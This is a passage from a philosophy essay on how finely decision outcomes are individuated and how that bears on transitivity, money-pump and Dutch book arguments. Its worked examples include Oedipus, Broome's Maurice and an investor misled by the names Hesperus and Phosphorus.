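The recipe extends to any number of goods and to any pattern of choices between pairs. It replaces each good X with a separate outcome, "X when the alternative was Y", for every alternative Y, so that each new outcome occurs in exactly one choice. It then assigns utility 1 to the outcome the agent takes in that choice and 0 to the one it leaves, or 1 to both if the agent is indifferent. The agent now always takes an outcome with the highest utility on offer, however erratic its choices are. If outcomes may be divided without limit, transitivity therefore excludes no pattern of choice, which is the emptiness problem. Filipović notes that Broome also raises this problem for independence, and that the philosopher James Dreier raises it for continuity.

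### Splitting by menu and splitting by presentation

Oedipus's outcomes differ from Maurice's in an important way, although he also has more of them than a critic might expect and it is natural to suspect him of the same trick.

Maurice's outcomes differ in what he turned down, so some pairs can never appear on one menu. If he is offered home or mountaineering, staying home becomes home-not-mountains, so nobody can offer him a choice between home-not-Rome and mountaineering. Yet transitivity requires him to prefer home-not-Rome to mountaineering, because he prefers home-not-Rome to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. It is hard to say what this preference would amount to. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, works with a definition common in economics, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given the choice, but Maurice can never have the choice between these two.

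Presentations do not depend on the menu in this way. A matchmaker can offer Oedipus two marriage contracts, one naming Jocasta and the other naming his mother, and he will sign the first, not knowing that both would bind him to the same woman. He can also choose between either contract and staying single. So he could reveal through his choices every preference that transitivity requires of him.

This is why transitivity still rules something out. Suppose Oedipus has heard of Jocasta, the queen of Thebes and the widow of King Laius, but doesn't realize they are the same woman. He prefers marrying Jocasta to marrying the queen, marrying the queen to marrying the widow, and marrying the widow to marrying Jocasta. There is only one woman, but if outcomes are presentations, there are three marriages, and his preferences among them form a cycle. His ignorance doesn't excuse the cycle, because his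 preferences would be just as cyclic if these were three different women.

Three presentations make three pairs, and a strict preference in each pair can go either way, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. Transitivity rules out the two that are cycles and allows the six that are rankings. With four presentations, it allows only 24 of 64 patterns, and with five, only 120 of 1,024. If we split outcomes by menu instead, it allows every pattern in each case.

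The axioms would be empty when applied to presentations only if every offer could count as a new presentation. Someone might claim that "Jocasta, mentioned alongside the queen" and "Jocasta, mentioned alongside the widow" are two ways of thinking of a woman, which would make the recipe work again. A natural way to block this is to treat presentations as different only when the agent could wonder whether they pick out the same thing. Oedipus can wonder whether Jocasta is the queen, but he can't sensibly wonder whether the Jocasta he was offered in the morning is the Jocasta he is offered in the afternoon, unless he has lost track of her.

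Some agents do lose track of whom they have met. If a veiled woman appears at each offer and Oedipus has no idea whether he has met her before, he may really have a new presentation every time, and transitivity then puts no limit on his choices among them. That seems right, and it resembles the result for Blume and colleagues' agent, which may have almost any preferences between descriptions if it takes few connections between them for granted. The constraint is weak because Oedipus knows so little, and it becomes stronger as he learns to recognise the woman.

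Distinguishing Maurice's two ways of staying at home is in one respect better founded than distinguishing Oedipus's marrying Jocasta from his marrying his mother. Maurice's options differ in fact, since only one involves refusing to climb, whereas Oedipus's are the same act under two descriptions. This difference matters for Broome's own remedy.

### Broome's two remedies

Broome offers two ways to stop the splitting. Both use what he calls a justifier, a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His principle of individuation says that we should count outcomes as different if and only if a justifier distinguishes them. His requirement of indifference lets people count outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between any two that differ by no justifier.

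The two remedies give the same verdicts for different reasons. Suppose Herb has no justifier for treating Fiat shares differently according to what else is on offer. Under the principle of individuation, there is only one Fiat outcome, so his preferences are cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, there are two Fiat outcomes, but he has to be indifferent between them. He violates this requirement because he ranks one above Renault and Volkswagen and the other below them. Maurice's preferences are permissible under both remedies if it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could be climbing, because cowardice makes staying at home a worse outcome than it would otherwise be.

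In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses a slightly different rule, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. The rules differ when two outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality forbids both a preference and indifference between them. Broome's principle would treat such outcomes as the same, since no preference between them is rational, and Gustafsson counts this against it. The two rules agree about Oedipus, because nobody thinks that an innocent marriage and an incestuous one are too unlike to compare.

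Broome thinks a Humean cannot accept either remedy, because both imply that some preferences are irrational however well they fit with her other preferences, which a Humean denies. He concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

Filipović objects that it is often hard to tell what counts as a justifier. In a variant of the example, Maurice is not worried about cowardice, but he knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether this feeling is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, but it is hard to see how to settle that without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings as different. If the feeling counts, Herb can reply that his hatred of Fiat is also an unpleasant feeling that a particular alternative causes. Broome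 would then need a list of the feelings that rationality allows.

This objection is less of a threat in the case of Oedipus. People disagree about whether feeling silly is a good reason to go mountaineering, but hardly anyone thinks that incest is a poor reason to avoid a marriage. His case is difficult because it is unclear whether there is any difference to which his reason could apply.

### Facts or beliefs

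Filipović describes a justifier as a fact about an outcome that changes how good it is. If that is right, no fact could justify Oedipus in preferring the marriage to Jocasta (J) to the marriage to his mother (M), because they are one event, equally good under either description. The principle of individuation then merges J and M into a single outcome m, which leaves him with m ≻ S and S ≻ m, and the usual definition of strict preference rules that out. He also violates the requirement of indifference, which requires J ∼ M, because he prefers J to M. On this reading, Broome's principles make Oedipus irrational because of something he has no means of knowing.

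Now suppose justifiers are differences that the agent believes exist. Oedipus thinks that marrying Jocasta would be innocent and that marrying his mother would be incest. If his beliefs were true, this difference would justify a preference, so J and M count as two outcomes and he may rank them as he does. He passes both of Broome's tests only on this second reading.

There is a good case for the second reading if the tests are about rationality. Another Oedipus in another city could have exactly the same memories, beliefs and desires, although his Jocasta really is a stranger to him. On the factual reading, only one of the two men is rational, even though nothing in their minds differs. Filipović points out that any limit imposed from outside the agent's own interests can have this kind of result.

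Broome's later work rules it out. In *John Broome*, an annotated list of his publications, Broome (2023) calls it a conceptual truth that rationality "supervenes on the mind", meaning that two people cannot differ in rationality without differing in some state of mind. This view comes from papers he wrote long after *Weighing Goods*, so it does not tell us what he meant by a justifier in 1991. But someone who holds it can hardly say that a groom's rationality depends on his bride's hidden identity.

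The factual reading is still useful, because Broome's wider theory in *Weighing Goods* is about goodness, and whether one outcome is better than another depends on what the outcomes are like, whatever anybody thinks. Marrying Jocasta would be no better for Oedipus than marrying his mother. If he prefers it, he has made a mistake about what is good, which is not the same as being irrational. Broome gives an everyday example. He prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to giving them a quick swish, because he thinks it is good for them, but his dentist has been hinting that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, the brushing Broome prefers is worse for him, but nobody would call his preferences inconsistent.

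Hume himself located the fault in the belief. He wrote that a desire can be unreasonable only by resting on a false judgment, and that even then it is "not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgement". Oedipus fits this description well. There is nothing wrong with wanting to marry Jocasta or to avoid incest, but he falsely believes that he can do both.

The belief reading need not bring back the emptiness problem, even though some set of beliefs would make sense of any cycle, because we have no reason to credit someone with those beliefs without other evidence of them. Herb could be excused if he believed that Fiat shares always fall when somebody compares them with Volkswagen shares, but that belief would also show up elsewhere, for instance in how he would bet on the price of Fiat. He has no such belief in the original story, and the test still catches him.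 The belief reading is also stricter than the bare claim that presentations are outcomes. If Oedipus thinks "Jocasta" and "Epicaste" name two women who are alike in everything that matters, it is not clear that he has a justifier for preferring one to the other.

Once Oedipus learns who Jocasta is, he loses the belief that justified his preference. Whether he could then rank the two presentations differently is a separate question.

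### Dreier's imagined choices

Dreier wanted to rescue the moderate Humean without judging anyone's desires. In *Rational preference* (1996), he writes that Humeanism has "very strong attractions". He proposes taking seriously the preferences that can never guide a choice, such as a preference for home-not-Rome over mountaineering. Maurice can never face that choice, but he can ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than climb if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would, his preferences are transitive, and if not, they are irrational. They are also irrational if he has never noticed the cycle and does not care what he is turning down.

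Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs. Three of them are choices he actually faces. The other three (home-not-Rome against mountaineering, Rome against home-not-mountains, and the two ways of staying at home against each other) are only imaginary choices, and Dreier's test applies to them. Transitivity therefore constrains his preferences but not what he does, since all eight patterns of choice between home, Rome and mountaineering are still open to him if he has suitable preferences over the imaginary pairs. Broome had already said that a Humean must let people have any pattern of "practical preferences", meaning preferences between things they could actually choose between.

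Filipović uses Herb to argue this point. Herb would quite plausibly rank "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" above Volkswagen, because he objects to Fiat only when Volkswagen is the alternative. He would then pass Dreier's test, yet his choices would look as circular as before. Filipović grants that people can know their imaginary preferences fairly well, but sees no reason why having them should make a set of choices rational.

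Mamou argues that the test can also go wrong in the other direction. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Asked to compare home-not-Rome with mountaineering, she would presumably choose mountaineering. So she fails the test, although her reasons seem no worse than Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome so much that she ranks home-not-Rome above mountaineering. She passes the test because of this preference, but it has nothing to do with cowardice about the mountains, which the test was meant to detect in Maurice.

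Dreier has a fairly good reply to the first case. What varies with the menu for Mauricette is Rome, so we should split Rome and leave home alone. Her ranking becomes

Rome-not-mountains ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome-not-home

and the question to put to her is whether she would prefer Rome to home if going there did not make her homesick. Since she loves the city, she may well say yes. Mamou anticipates something like this and objects that an agent would then have to check every preference that depends on the alternatives before knowing whether she is rational. If we split all three of Maurice's options by menu, there are six outcomes and fifteen pairs, of which he can face only three. The demand is heavy, but a standard for ideally rational agents may be heavy, so the stronger objection seems to be the one about Herb.

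Dreier's device is unnecessary for Oedipus. A matchmaker can present J, S and M to him two at a time, and his answers are ordinary preferences that guide his choices.

### Mamou's complete descriptions

Mamou thinks Broome expects decision theory to do something it was never meant to do. Textbook problems about betting on the colour of a ball give the payoffs in money, on the assumption that nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. If someone did care, the colour would belong in the description. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave decision theory one of its standard forms, required that the states "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou generalises this into an assumption that the description of a decision problem already contains everything that matters to the agent, and the axioms apply only to problems described in this way.

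If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" capture all Maurice cares about, his preferences are cyclic and he is irrational. If he also cares about avoiding cowardice, he has four outcomes and is rational. He then has to pick one description, since they cannot both be complete, but deciding between them is not a task for decision theory. Mamou assigns it to a separate theory of representation, which has yet to be worked out. He agrees with Pettit that decision theory needs help in saying what outcomes are, but doubts that the help has to come from folk psychology. He keeps the two theories apart because otherwise we could not tell a bad decision from a bad description, and an agent could always blame the description.

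He applies this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in which a disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. People usually prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, they usually prefer the gamble to the programme under which 400 will die. Mamou argues that these preferences are inconsistent only if the subjects regard "saved" and "not dead" as equivalent and care only about how many people live and die. If the wording matters to a subject, they face two different decision problems.

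One might hope that a different version of decision theory would make the whole issue go away. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the objects of preference are propositions, and dividing a proposition into parts never changes its value. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

Des(home) = Des(home and C)·P(C | home) + Des(home and not C)·P(not C | home)

where Des is desirability, Jeffrey's counterpart of expected utility. Suppose staying at home without cowardice is worth 10 to Maurice, Rome 6, mountaineering 3, and staying at home as a coward 0. If he thinks it as likely as not that he would look like a coward at home, plain "home" is worth 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5. It has one place in the ranking, below Rome and above mountaineering, and there is no cycle. Mamou replies that this does not tell us which proposition Maurice had in mind when he said he preferred home to Rome.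 He may have meant staying at home without cowardice, and then we still need to know how he represents his choices.

Jeffrey's formula helps Oedipus more. It gives the value of 89 for marrying Jocasta in the first table for the wedding. We can divide that marriage into an innocent case and an incestuous one without changing its value to him. It is therefore wrong to accuse him of inventing outcomes to save his consistency, because on this approach the finer outcomes determine the value of the coarser one and cannot be used to excuse just any choice.

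Mamou's assumption does not by itself settle how many outcomes Oedipus has. Oedipus cares whether his marriage is incestuous, so a complete description has to mention it. He believes "marrying Jocasta" describes an innocent marriage and leaves nothing out. An observer who knows the truth would add "incestuous", which makes it the same outcome as marrying his mother. So we again have to choose between facts and beliefs, this time by choosing who fills in the description. Mamou wants the description to capture what is relevant from the decision maker's own perspective, so the natural answer is that Oedipus fills it in, and in that case he passes.

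According to Filipović, Mamou has moved the emptiness problem without solving it. It matters a great deal to Herb whether Volkswagen is on offer, so a complete description of his problem will mention it, and his preferences will count as transitive. Filipović argues that this happens because the same interests determine both which outcomes to distinguish and how to rank them. If an agent ranks Fiat high in one comparison and low in another, it must see some difference between the two cases, and that difference is enough to split Fiat into two outcomes and remove the conflict.

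This is a strong objection in Herb's case, but it does not apply to Oedipus. He distinguishes Jocasta from his mother because he believes they are two women, not because he wants to rank them differently, and he would believe this even if he had no wish to marry anyone. His beliefs settle what the outcomes are before his desires rank them, so when his desires fit together, that is a fact about him rather than about the method.

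### The cost to the money pump

Even if Mamou's solution works, a Humean who adopts it may no longer be able to defend the axioms with money pumps. Filipović (2023) argues this in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, and the later paper extends the argument to every kind of finer individuation.

Suppose Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. So far he has home-not-Rome, his favourite outcome. The trader then offers him mountaineering again. If Maurice refuses, he will be staying at home after turning down the mountains, which is his least favourite outcome, so he pays a third time and goes mountaineering. He is back where he started with less money. His ranking of the four outcomes was transitive throughout, so satisfying transitivity at that level did not protect him. (This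 is the simple pump, which a customer with foresight can escape.)

Broome answers that the trader cheated. By offering mountaineering, the trader turned home-not-Rome into home-not-mountains, which Broome compares to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Being vulnerable to such treatment is no evidence of irrationality. Filipović replies that the trader had no unfair advantage, such as knowing something that Maurice did not. If conforming to the axioms is supposed to have a practical benefit, it ought to protect people from this kind of deal.

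Broome may well be right about Maurice, but that does not help the moderate Humean. The money pump depends on goods that stay the same as they change hands. If outcomes stay the same in this way, the argument works, but it also implies that Maurice is irrational, and he seems reasonable. If we distinguish outcomes by what the agent turned down, the argument no longer counts against Maurice, but the trader has no stable goods with which to show that Herb is irrational. A Humean could try to save the argument by ruling out Herb's way of distinguishing outcomes and allowing Maurice's, which would mean accepting something like Broome's principle.

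In his defence of money pumps, for example, Gustafsson considers an agent that escapes a pump by distinguishing A⁻, which is A with slightly less money, from "A⁻ when you could have kept A". He answers that rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between the two. That may be true, but it is a claim about which individual preferences are rational, and Humeans do not believe there are any truths of that kind.

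Filipović would give up the fine outcomes and accept that transitivity is not required of everyone in every situation. Maurice could keep his cyclic preferences and avoid going round in a circle by taking the first option he finds acceptable, a method known as satisficing. Filipović adds that actual exploitation seems to be rare. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked at more than 100 studies of people violating the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had turned them into money pumps. This is evidence against treating the pump as a warning about everyday life, but it is weaker evidence against Gustafsson's version, which requires only one possible situation.

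The dilemma does not arise in the same way for presentations. A contract to marry Jocasta stays the same whatever the matchmaker offers next, so people can trade such contracts even though the contracts distinguish outcomes more finely than the women's identities do. The simple pump works with three contracts on an Oedipus who prefers Jocasta to the queen, the queen to the widow and the widow to Jocasta, and he ends up buying back the contract he started with. Neither he nor the matchmaker needs to know that all three bind him to the same woman. The original Oedipus, with J ≻ S ≻ M, would refuse such a cycle of trades, because he has no reason to pay to exchange Jocasta's contract for staying single, or staying single for his mother's contract.

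## Exploitation while the agent does not know the identity

The matchmaker needed Oedipus to have cyclic preferences in order to take money from him with three contracts. A trader who knows that two names refer to the same thing can take money from an agent who doesn't know this, even if the agent's preferences contain no cycle.

Suppose an investor thinks Hesperus is a thriving company and Phosphorus a failing one, and she values a share in Hesperus at 100 and a share in Phosphorus at 10. In fact one company does business under both names and issues one kind of share. She owns one of these shares, which her broker's statement lists as Phosphorus stock. A trader offers her 11 for it. She accepts, since it is worth only 10 to her, and thinks she has gained 1. The trader then offers to sell her a Hesperus share for 99. She accepts again, since that is worth 100 to her, and thinks she has gained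 another 1.

She has received 11 and paid 99, so she has 88 less in cash and owns the same kind of share as before. This loss doesn't depend on what the share is really worth, because she could have kept it for free. By her own reckoning, though, she is 2 better off, because she began with a share worth 10 to her and now has one worth 100 to her and 88 less in cash.

The trader can't do this twice with the same share. She now thinks of it as Hesperus stock and won't sell it for less than 100, whereas someone with cyclic preferences would always be ready for the next trade. Still, she has paid 88 for nothing, and we might think this shows she is incoherent.

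### A fact she lacks

Coherent people often lose money. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Betty, who is certain that someone has just tossed a fair coin but can't see the result. Betty pays £0.50 for a bet that returns £1 if the coin landed heads. The coin landed tails, so she loses her money, but nothing is wrong with her credences.

Alan, another of Mahtani's characters, is in a worse position. He has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He will therefore pay £0.60 for a bet that returns £1 if all whales are mammals, and £0.50 for a bet that returns £1 if not all of them are. Exactly one bet will pay out, so he spends £1.10 and gets £1 back. A bookie could work this out from Alan's credences without knowing anything about whales.

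Betty would also be sure to lose to a bookie who looked at the coin and offered her the bet only when it had landed tails. Mahtani does not count this as a Dutch book, because the bookie's plan depends on a fact that he can't learn from Betty's credences. If we did count such plans, anyone who ever changed her mind would be incoherent. Suppose that in the morning you have a credence of 1/2 that the cricket will be cancelled, and that by lunchtime dark clouds have raised it to 3/4. A bookie who knew in advance that this would happen could pay you £0.50 in the morning for a bet that pays him £1 if the cricket is cancelled, then sell the same bet back to you at lunchtime for £0.75. You would lose £0.25 whether or not the cricket was cancelled.

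The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also distinguishes a defect internal to the agent from a loss that requires the bookie to have better factual knowledge. The investor's loss seems to be the second kind. The trader had to know that Hesperus stock is Phosphorus stock to know that his two offers would cost her 88, and he could not have learned that from her attitudes.

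*Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a different criterion, suggested by R. A. Briggs, on which whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects matters more than whether he knows more than she does. It is not obvious how this applies to the investor. She expects the trader to buy Phosphorus stock at 11 and sell Hesperus stock at 99, and he does, but he also sells her own share back to her, which she does not expect. We would have to decide how to individuate his actions before applying the criterion.

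The comparison with Betty also has a weakness, because the coin could have landed heads. But if a name stands for the same thing in every possible world, as Kripke holds, Hesperus stock could not have been anything other than Phosphorus stock. So if a "guaranteed" loss is one that happens in every possible world where the agent makes the trades, the investor's loss is guaranteed and Betty's is not.

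This reading of "guaranteed" has unwelcome results elsewhere. Chalmers links credences to betting odds, so if Don Foster's credence that Tinasky is Hawkins is 0.5, he would regard it as fair to receive £0.50 in return for paying £1 if Tinasky is Hawkins. If they are the same man, they are the same man in every possible world, so he loses £0.50 in all of them. If studying the letters raises his credence to 0.99, he still loses £0.01 in every world on a bet at the new odds. He would therefore count as incoherent both before and after doing excellent research. Mahtani points out in a later paper, *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, that the same is true of anyone less than certain that George Orwell is Eric Blair.

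### Mahtani's test

Mahtani's 2015 paper offers a finer sense of "guaranteed", although it addresses a different problem. Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but her credence that this is her credence is only 0.8. A bookie who can see her credences will give her £0.80 if she agrees to pay him £1 should her credence be 0.75. Since it is, she loses £0.20. Mahtani thinks that a coherent person need not know her own credences so exactly, and wants a test that still counts Alan as incoherent but not Charlotte.

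The idea comes from logic. An interpretation assigns meanings to all the non-logical words in a set of sentences, and the set is consistent if there is an interpretation under which every sentence in it is true. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is mistaken but consistent, because "all pencils are fish" would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. If he also believes that some pencil is not a fish, he is inconsistent. Logical words like "all" and "not" keep their meanings, so no interpretation makes both sentences true.

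Mahtani applies this to credences as follows.

1. Write down the claims in which the agent has a credence, and the credence next to each.
2. Hide the meanings of the non-logical words from the bookie. He can see that one claim is the negation of another, but not what either is about. He may know other facts about the world.
3. Let him design a book of bets on these claims at prices the agent considers fair.
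4. Work out the agent's total gain or loss under every interpretation. The book shows that she is incoherent only if she loses under all of them.

Alan loses £0.10 whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean, so he fails. Betty passes because "the coin landed heads" could have meant that London is in England, in which case she would have won £0.50. Charlotte passes because "credence" could have meant something else, such as half of what we call a credence. Foster passes because "Tinasky" and "Hawkins" could have named two different people. He would fail if he had a credence of 0.5 that Tinasky is Tinasky, because "Tinasky is Tinasky" is true whoever Tinasky is, at least if we count the "is" of identity as a logical word.

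Mahtani's test varies the meanings of the words and keeps the world fixed, so "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" can refer to different things. Briggs had earlier proposed the reverse, varying the world and keeping the meanings fixed. With ordinary possible worlds, Briggs's test could not help the investor, because Hesperus stock is Phosphorus stock in all of them, but Briggs has a special kind of possible world in mind.

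### From bets to trades

Mahtani's test is for bets on sentences, and the investor has made no bets, so we have to extend it to trades. One way is to hold fixed the order of the trades, the prices and the value she puts on each asset under each name, and to vary what the names stand for. This fits Mahtani's view, defended elsewhere, that credences are about objects under designators. A series of trades then shows that the investor is incoherent only if, whatever the names stand for, she ends up with the assets she started with and less money.

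| | If the names stand for two assets | If the names stand for one asset |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Phosphorus stock, worth 10 to her | the asset |
| After the sale | 11 in cash | 11 in cash |
| After the purchase | Hesperus stock, worth 100 to her, and 88 less in cash | the asset, and 88 less in cash |
| Result | a gain of 2 by her own valuation | a loss of 88 |

She passes, because she would have gained 2 if the names had stood for two things.

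Now suppose the same company also trades as Venus, and a second investor prefers Hesperus stock to Phosphorus stock, Phosphorus stock to Venus stock, and Venus stock to Hesperus stock. If she starts with Venus stock and pays 1 for each swap, the simple money pump takes her round the cycle and back to Venus stock, 3 poorer. The three names could all refer to one thing, they could refer to three different things, or any two of them could share a referent, which makes five possible cases. She fails the test because she loses 3 in every case, since she has whatever "Venus stock" refers to at both the start and the end.

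She could avoid this money pump by looking ahead, but the version in which she pays at the start leads to the same conclusion, because she thinks of what she keeps under the same name throughout.

### Problems with the test

Passing the test does not prove that someone is coherent. Pust argues in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that some mistakes in reasoning do not show up in the logical form of what a person believes. Someone might be fairly confident that Ann is taller than Bea and that Bea is taller than Cleo, but much less confident that Ann is taller than Cleo. A bookie who doesn't know what "taller than" means can't be sure of winning money from this person, yet the person seems as confused as Alan.

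The same problem affects the extension to trades. Suppose an investor sells "a dozen shares" for 11 and buys back "twelve shares" of the same stock for 99. She passes the test because "dozen" could have meant ten, but she should have realised what she was doing. List makes a similar distinction for credences. It is plausibly irrational to have different credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", which are transparently equivalent, but not in "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer".

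Pust thinks a Dutch book should reveal a failure of rationality that we can detect without empirical information about the world outside the agent's credences. By this broader standard, the person who is confused about heights and the investor who buys back her dozen shares both count as irrational. The original investor still does not, because nobody can discover that Hesperus stock is Phosphorus stock just by thinking about it. Pust says that rationality alone does not require anyone to be certain that Cicero is Tully. He also argues that Mahtani's test does not clear Charlotte of irrationality, because "my current credence" may belong to the vocabulary of logic. But he agrees that proper names do not, so this objection does not affect the investor.

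Mahtani notes that the test can also count coherent people as incoherent. The sentence "there are at least two things" is true and contains only logical words, so reinterpreting non-logical words can't make it false. A bookie who knows it is true can therefore win money from anyone who is less than certain of it, even if they are coherent and merely deluded. To fix this, Mahtani requires that the bookie know nothing that would let him rule out a logically possible world.

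### Choosing between tests

In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani is more sceptical of the whole approach. "Guaranteed to lose" could mean many things, and the different meanings lead to different verdicts. We can apply four of these meanings to Betty, the original investor with her two names, and the investor with the cycle.

| A loss is guaranteed if it happens | Betty | Two names | Cycle |
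|---|---|---|---|
| in the actual world | yes | yes | yes |
| in every metaphysically possible world where the agent makes the bets or trades | no | yes | yes |
| in every such world that is possible for all the agent knows | no | no | yes |
| under every interpretation | no | no | yes |

The third reading resembles a proposal by Richard Pettigrew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours his proposal over the second reading because his does not count people as irrational merely for doubting some metaphysical truths.

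Mahtani argues that we have no neutral way to choose among the readings. If failing on at least one reading makes someone irrational, then nearly everybody is irrational, since one reading considers only the actual world. If someone must fail on every reading to be irrational, then there may be no irrational people, because some readings are very strange. We could give "irrational" a separate sense for each reading, but calling someone irrational would then convey very little. And if we pick the reading that gives plausible verdicts, we are relying on our prior judgment about who is rational, when the Dutch book was meant to justify that judgment. Mahtani concludes that Dutch books can't justify any principle of rationality.

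This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the reinterpretation test to refute a critic who thinks that only referents matter, because the critic can adopt the second reading. The critic would then have to say that Foster was irrational too, which seems a serious drawback. The case against the investor with cyclic preferences depends much less on the choice of reading, since she loses on all four.

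### Pierre

The most famous example of someone in the investor's situation is Pierre, from Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about a city called Londres and comes to believe that it is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English and decides that London is not pretty, without realising that it is Londres. In English, we would report that he believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty.

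Kripke does not say which of these beliefs Pierre really has, and presents the case as an unsolved puzzle. But he is clear that Pierre has not reasoned badly. In a passage that David Lewis quotes in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* (1981), Kripke supposes that Pierre is a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Pierre still could not work out by logic alone that one of his beliefs is false, because, in Kripke's words, he "lacks information, not logical acumen". The investor is in the same position, since checking her reasoning and arithmetic would not show her that she had lost 88.

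McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle extends beyond belief and names. Pierre could point at the same city twice, take it for two cities, and think that one is attractive and the other is not. His confusion could cost him money. Schwarz imagines him at a French travel agency in London, trying to buy a ticket to London. If the agency sells him one, he pays to travel to the city he is already in.

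### A trader who knows more

Even if the investor is coherent, she is 88 poorer, and she may lose much more. Suppose she makes the same mistake with ten pairs of names, at the same prices. A trader who knows the identities can repeat the trades with each pair, leaving her with the same ten assets and 880 less. She would have kept that money if she had known the identities. By her own reckoning she has made a profit of 20, so her accounts won't show that anything is wrong.

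The investor's choices depend on how an offer is put to her, since she will pay 99 for a share under one name and sell it for 11 under another. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book argument, thought it absurd to choose in this way, and held that anyone who violates the laws of probability will do so. Someone might therefore say that she is irrational after all. But unlike Alan, who needs only logic to see that his two bets can't both be fair, she can't tell by logic alone that the two names stand for one share.

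It is also normal for her to be vulnerable to people who know more than she does. If Hesperus really were a separate company and the trader had inside information that it was about to collapse, he could sell her a worthless share for 99. She would lose more than she did in the trick with the names, but nobody would call her incoherent for it.

The practical lesson for her is to allow for the possibility that two names stand for one thing. Let p be her credence that Hesperus stock is Phosphorus stock, and suppose that she would value them at 100 and 10 if they were different. Her expected gain from making both trades is

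2·(1−p) − 88·p

which is positive only if p is below 1/45, or about 2.2 percent. Since each trade earns her so little, even a slight suspicion should be enough to make her refuse the pair.

The offers may give her grounds for suspicion. The trader keeps paying slightly more than she thinks one asset is worth and charging slightly less than she thinks another is worth, with one pair of names after another. He may disagree with her about the companies, or he may know something she does not. If her credence that two names stand for the same asset rises above 1/45 and she still makes both trades, she is acting against her own expected utility, and we can criticise her for that whether or not they do.

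## Exploitation when the agent learns the identity

Suppose the companies registry will announce tomorrow whether one company or two issues the Hesperus and Phosphorus shares, and both the investor and the trader will read the announcement. The trader then knows no more than she does, but he can deal with her both before and after the news, and he may be able to profit if the prices she accepts at the two times are inconsistent. To be sure of a profit, he needs a Dutch strategy, a plan of offers that depends on what she learns and leaves her worse off whatever the answer is.

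### Prices that allow for the news

Suppose her credence that Hesperus is Phosphorus is 0.2. If they are two companies, she values a Hesperus share at 100 and a Phosphorus share at 10, as before. If they are one company, she values its shares at 40, because she thinks such a company would be weaker than a separate Hesperus and stronger than a separate Phosphorus. (The argument would work with any figure, and whether coherence could ever dictate one is a separate question.) Her prices today are then

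Hesperus: 0.8·100 + 0.2·40 = 88

Phosphorus: 0.8·10 + 0.2·40 = 16

Tomorrow she will value Hesperus at 100 or 40, and Phosphorus at 10 or 40. Both prices are certain to change, but each price today is the expected value of tomorrow's price, which protects her from exploitation.

To see how, let the trader sell her h Hesperus shares and f Phosphorus shares at today's prices, then close out the deal tomorrow at her new prices. (A negative number means that she sells to him.) He may also sell her a bet that returns k if the two companies are one, for which she will pay 0.2k. Her overall gain is

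−48h + 24f + 0.8k if they are one company

12h − 6f − 0.2k if they are two

The first amount is −4 times the second, whatever numbers he picks. If she loses in one case, she gains in the other, so he can't make her lose in both.

For example, he could buy a Phosphorus share from her for 16 and sell her a Hesperus share for 88. She loses 72 if Phosphorus and Hesperus are one company and gains 18 if they are two. A trader who read the registry's records early would still be certain to make 72 from her, as in the earlier two-name trick, but one who has to wait for the news might lose 18.

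Brian Skyrms proved a general result of this kind in 1987. Conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, replaces the old credence in H with p(H | E) when the agent learns E. According to Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Skyrms showed that no Dutch strategy works against an agent who satisfies the axioms of probability, follows this rule, and learns which of several exclusive possibilities is true.

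Each possibility must have a credence strictly between 0 and 1, so the states again can't be metaphysically possible worlds. Rescorla therefore denies that someone who bets against this identity faces a sure loss, because for all she knows she could win.

The same reasoning applies to Oedipus and the oracle. If he learns the truth and calls off the wedding, he reverses his choice, but he had already allowed for that possibility when he valued marrying Jocasta at 89.

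### A price that will not match

Now suppose the investor still says today that a share would be worth 40 if the two companies were one. But if she learns that they are one, she will get carried away and value it at 60. The trader knows this about her, and she owns a Hesperus share. He makes three offers:

1. Today he offers her 40 for the share, the sale to be void if there are two companies. She thinks this is fair.
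2. Today he also sells her, for 4, a bet that returns 20 if there is one company. This is fair too, because 0.2·20 = 4.
3. Tomorrow, if the registry reports that there is one company, he offers to sell the share back to her for 60. By then she thinks that this is fair.

| | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sale today | +40 | void |
| Bet | +16 | −4 |
| Buying back tomorrow | −60 | no offer |
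| Total | −4 | −4 |

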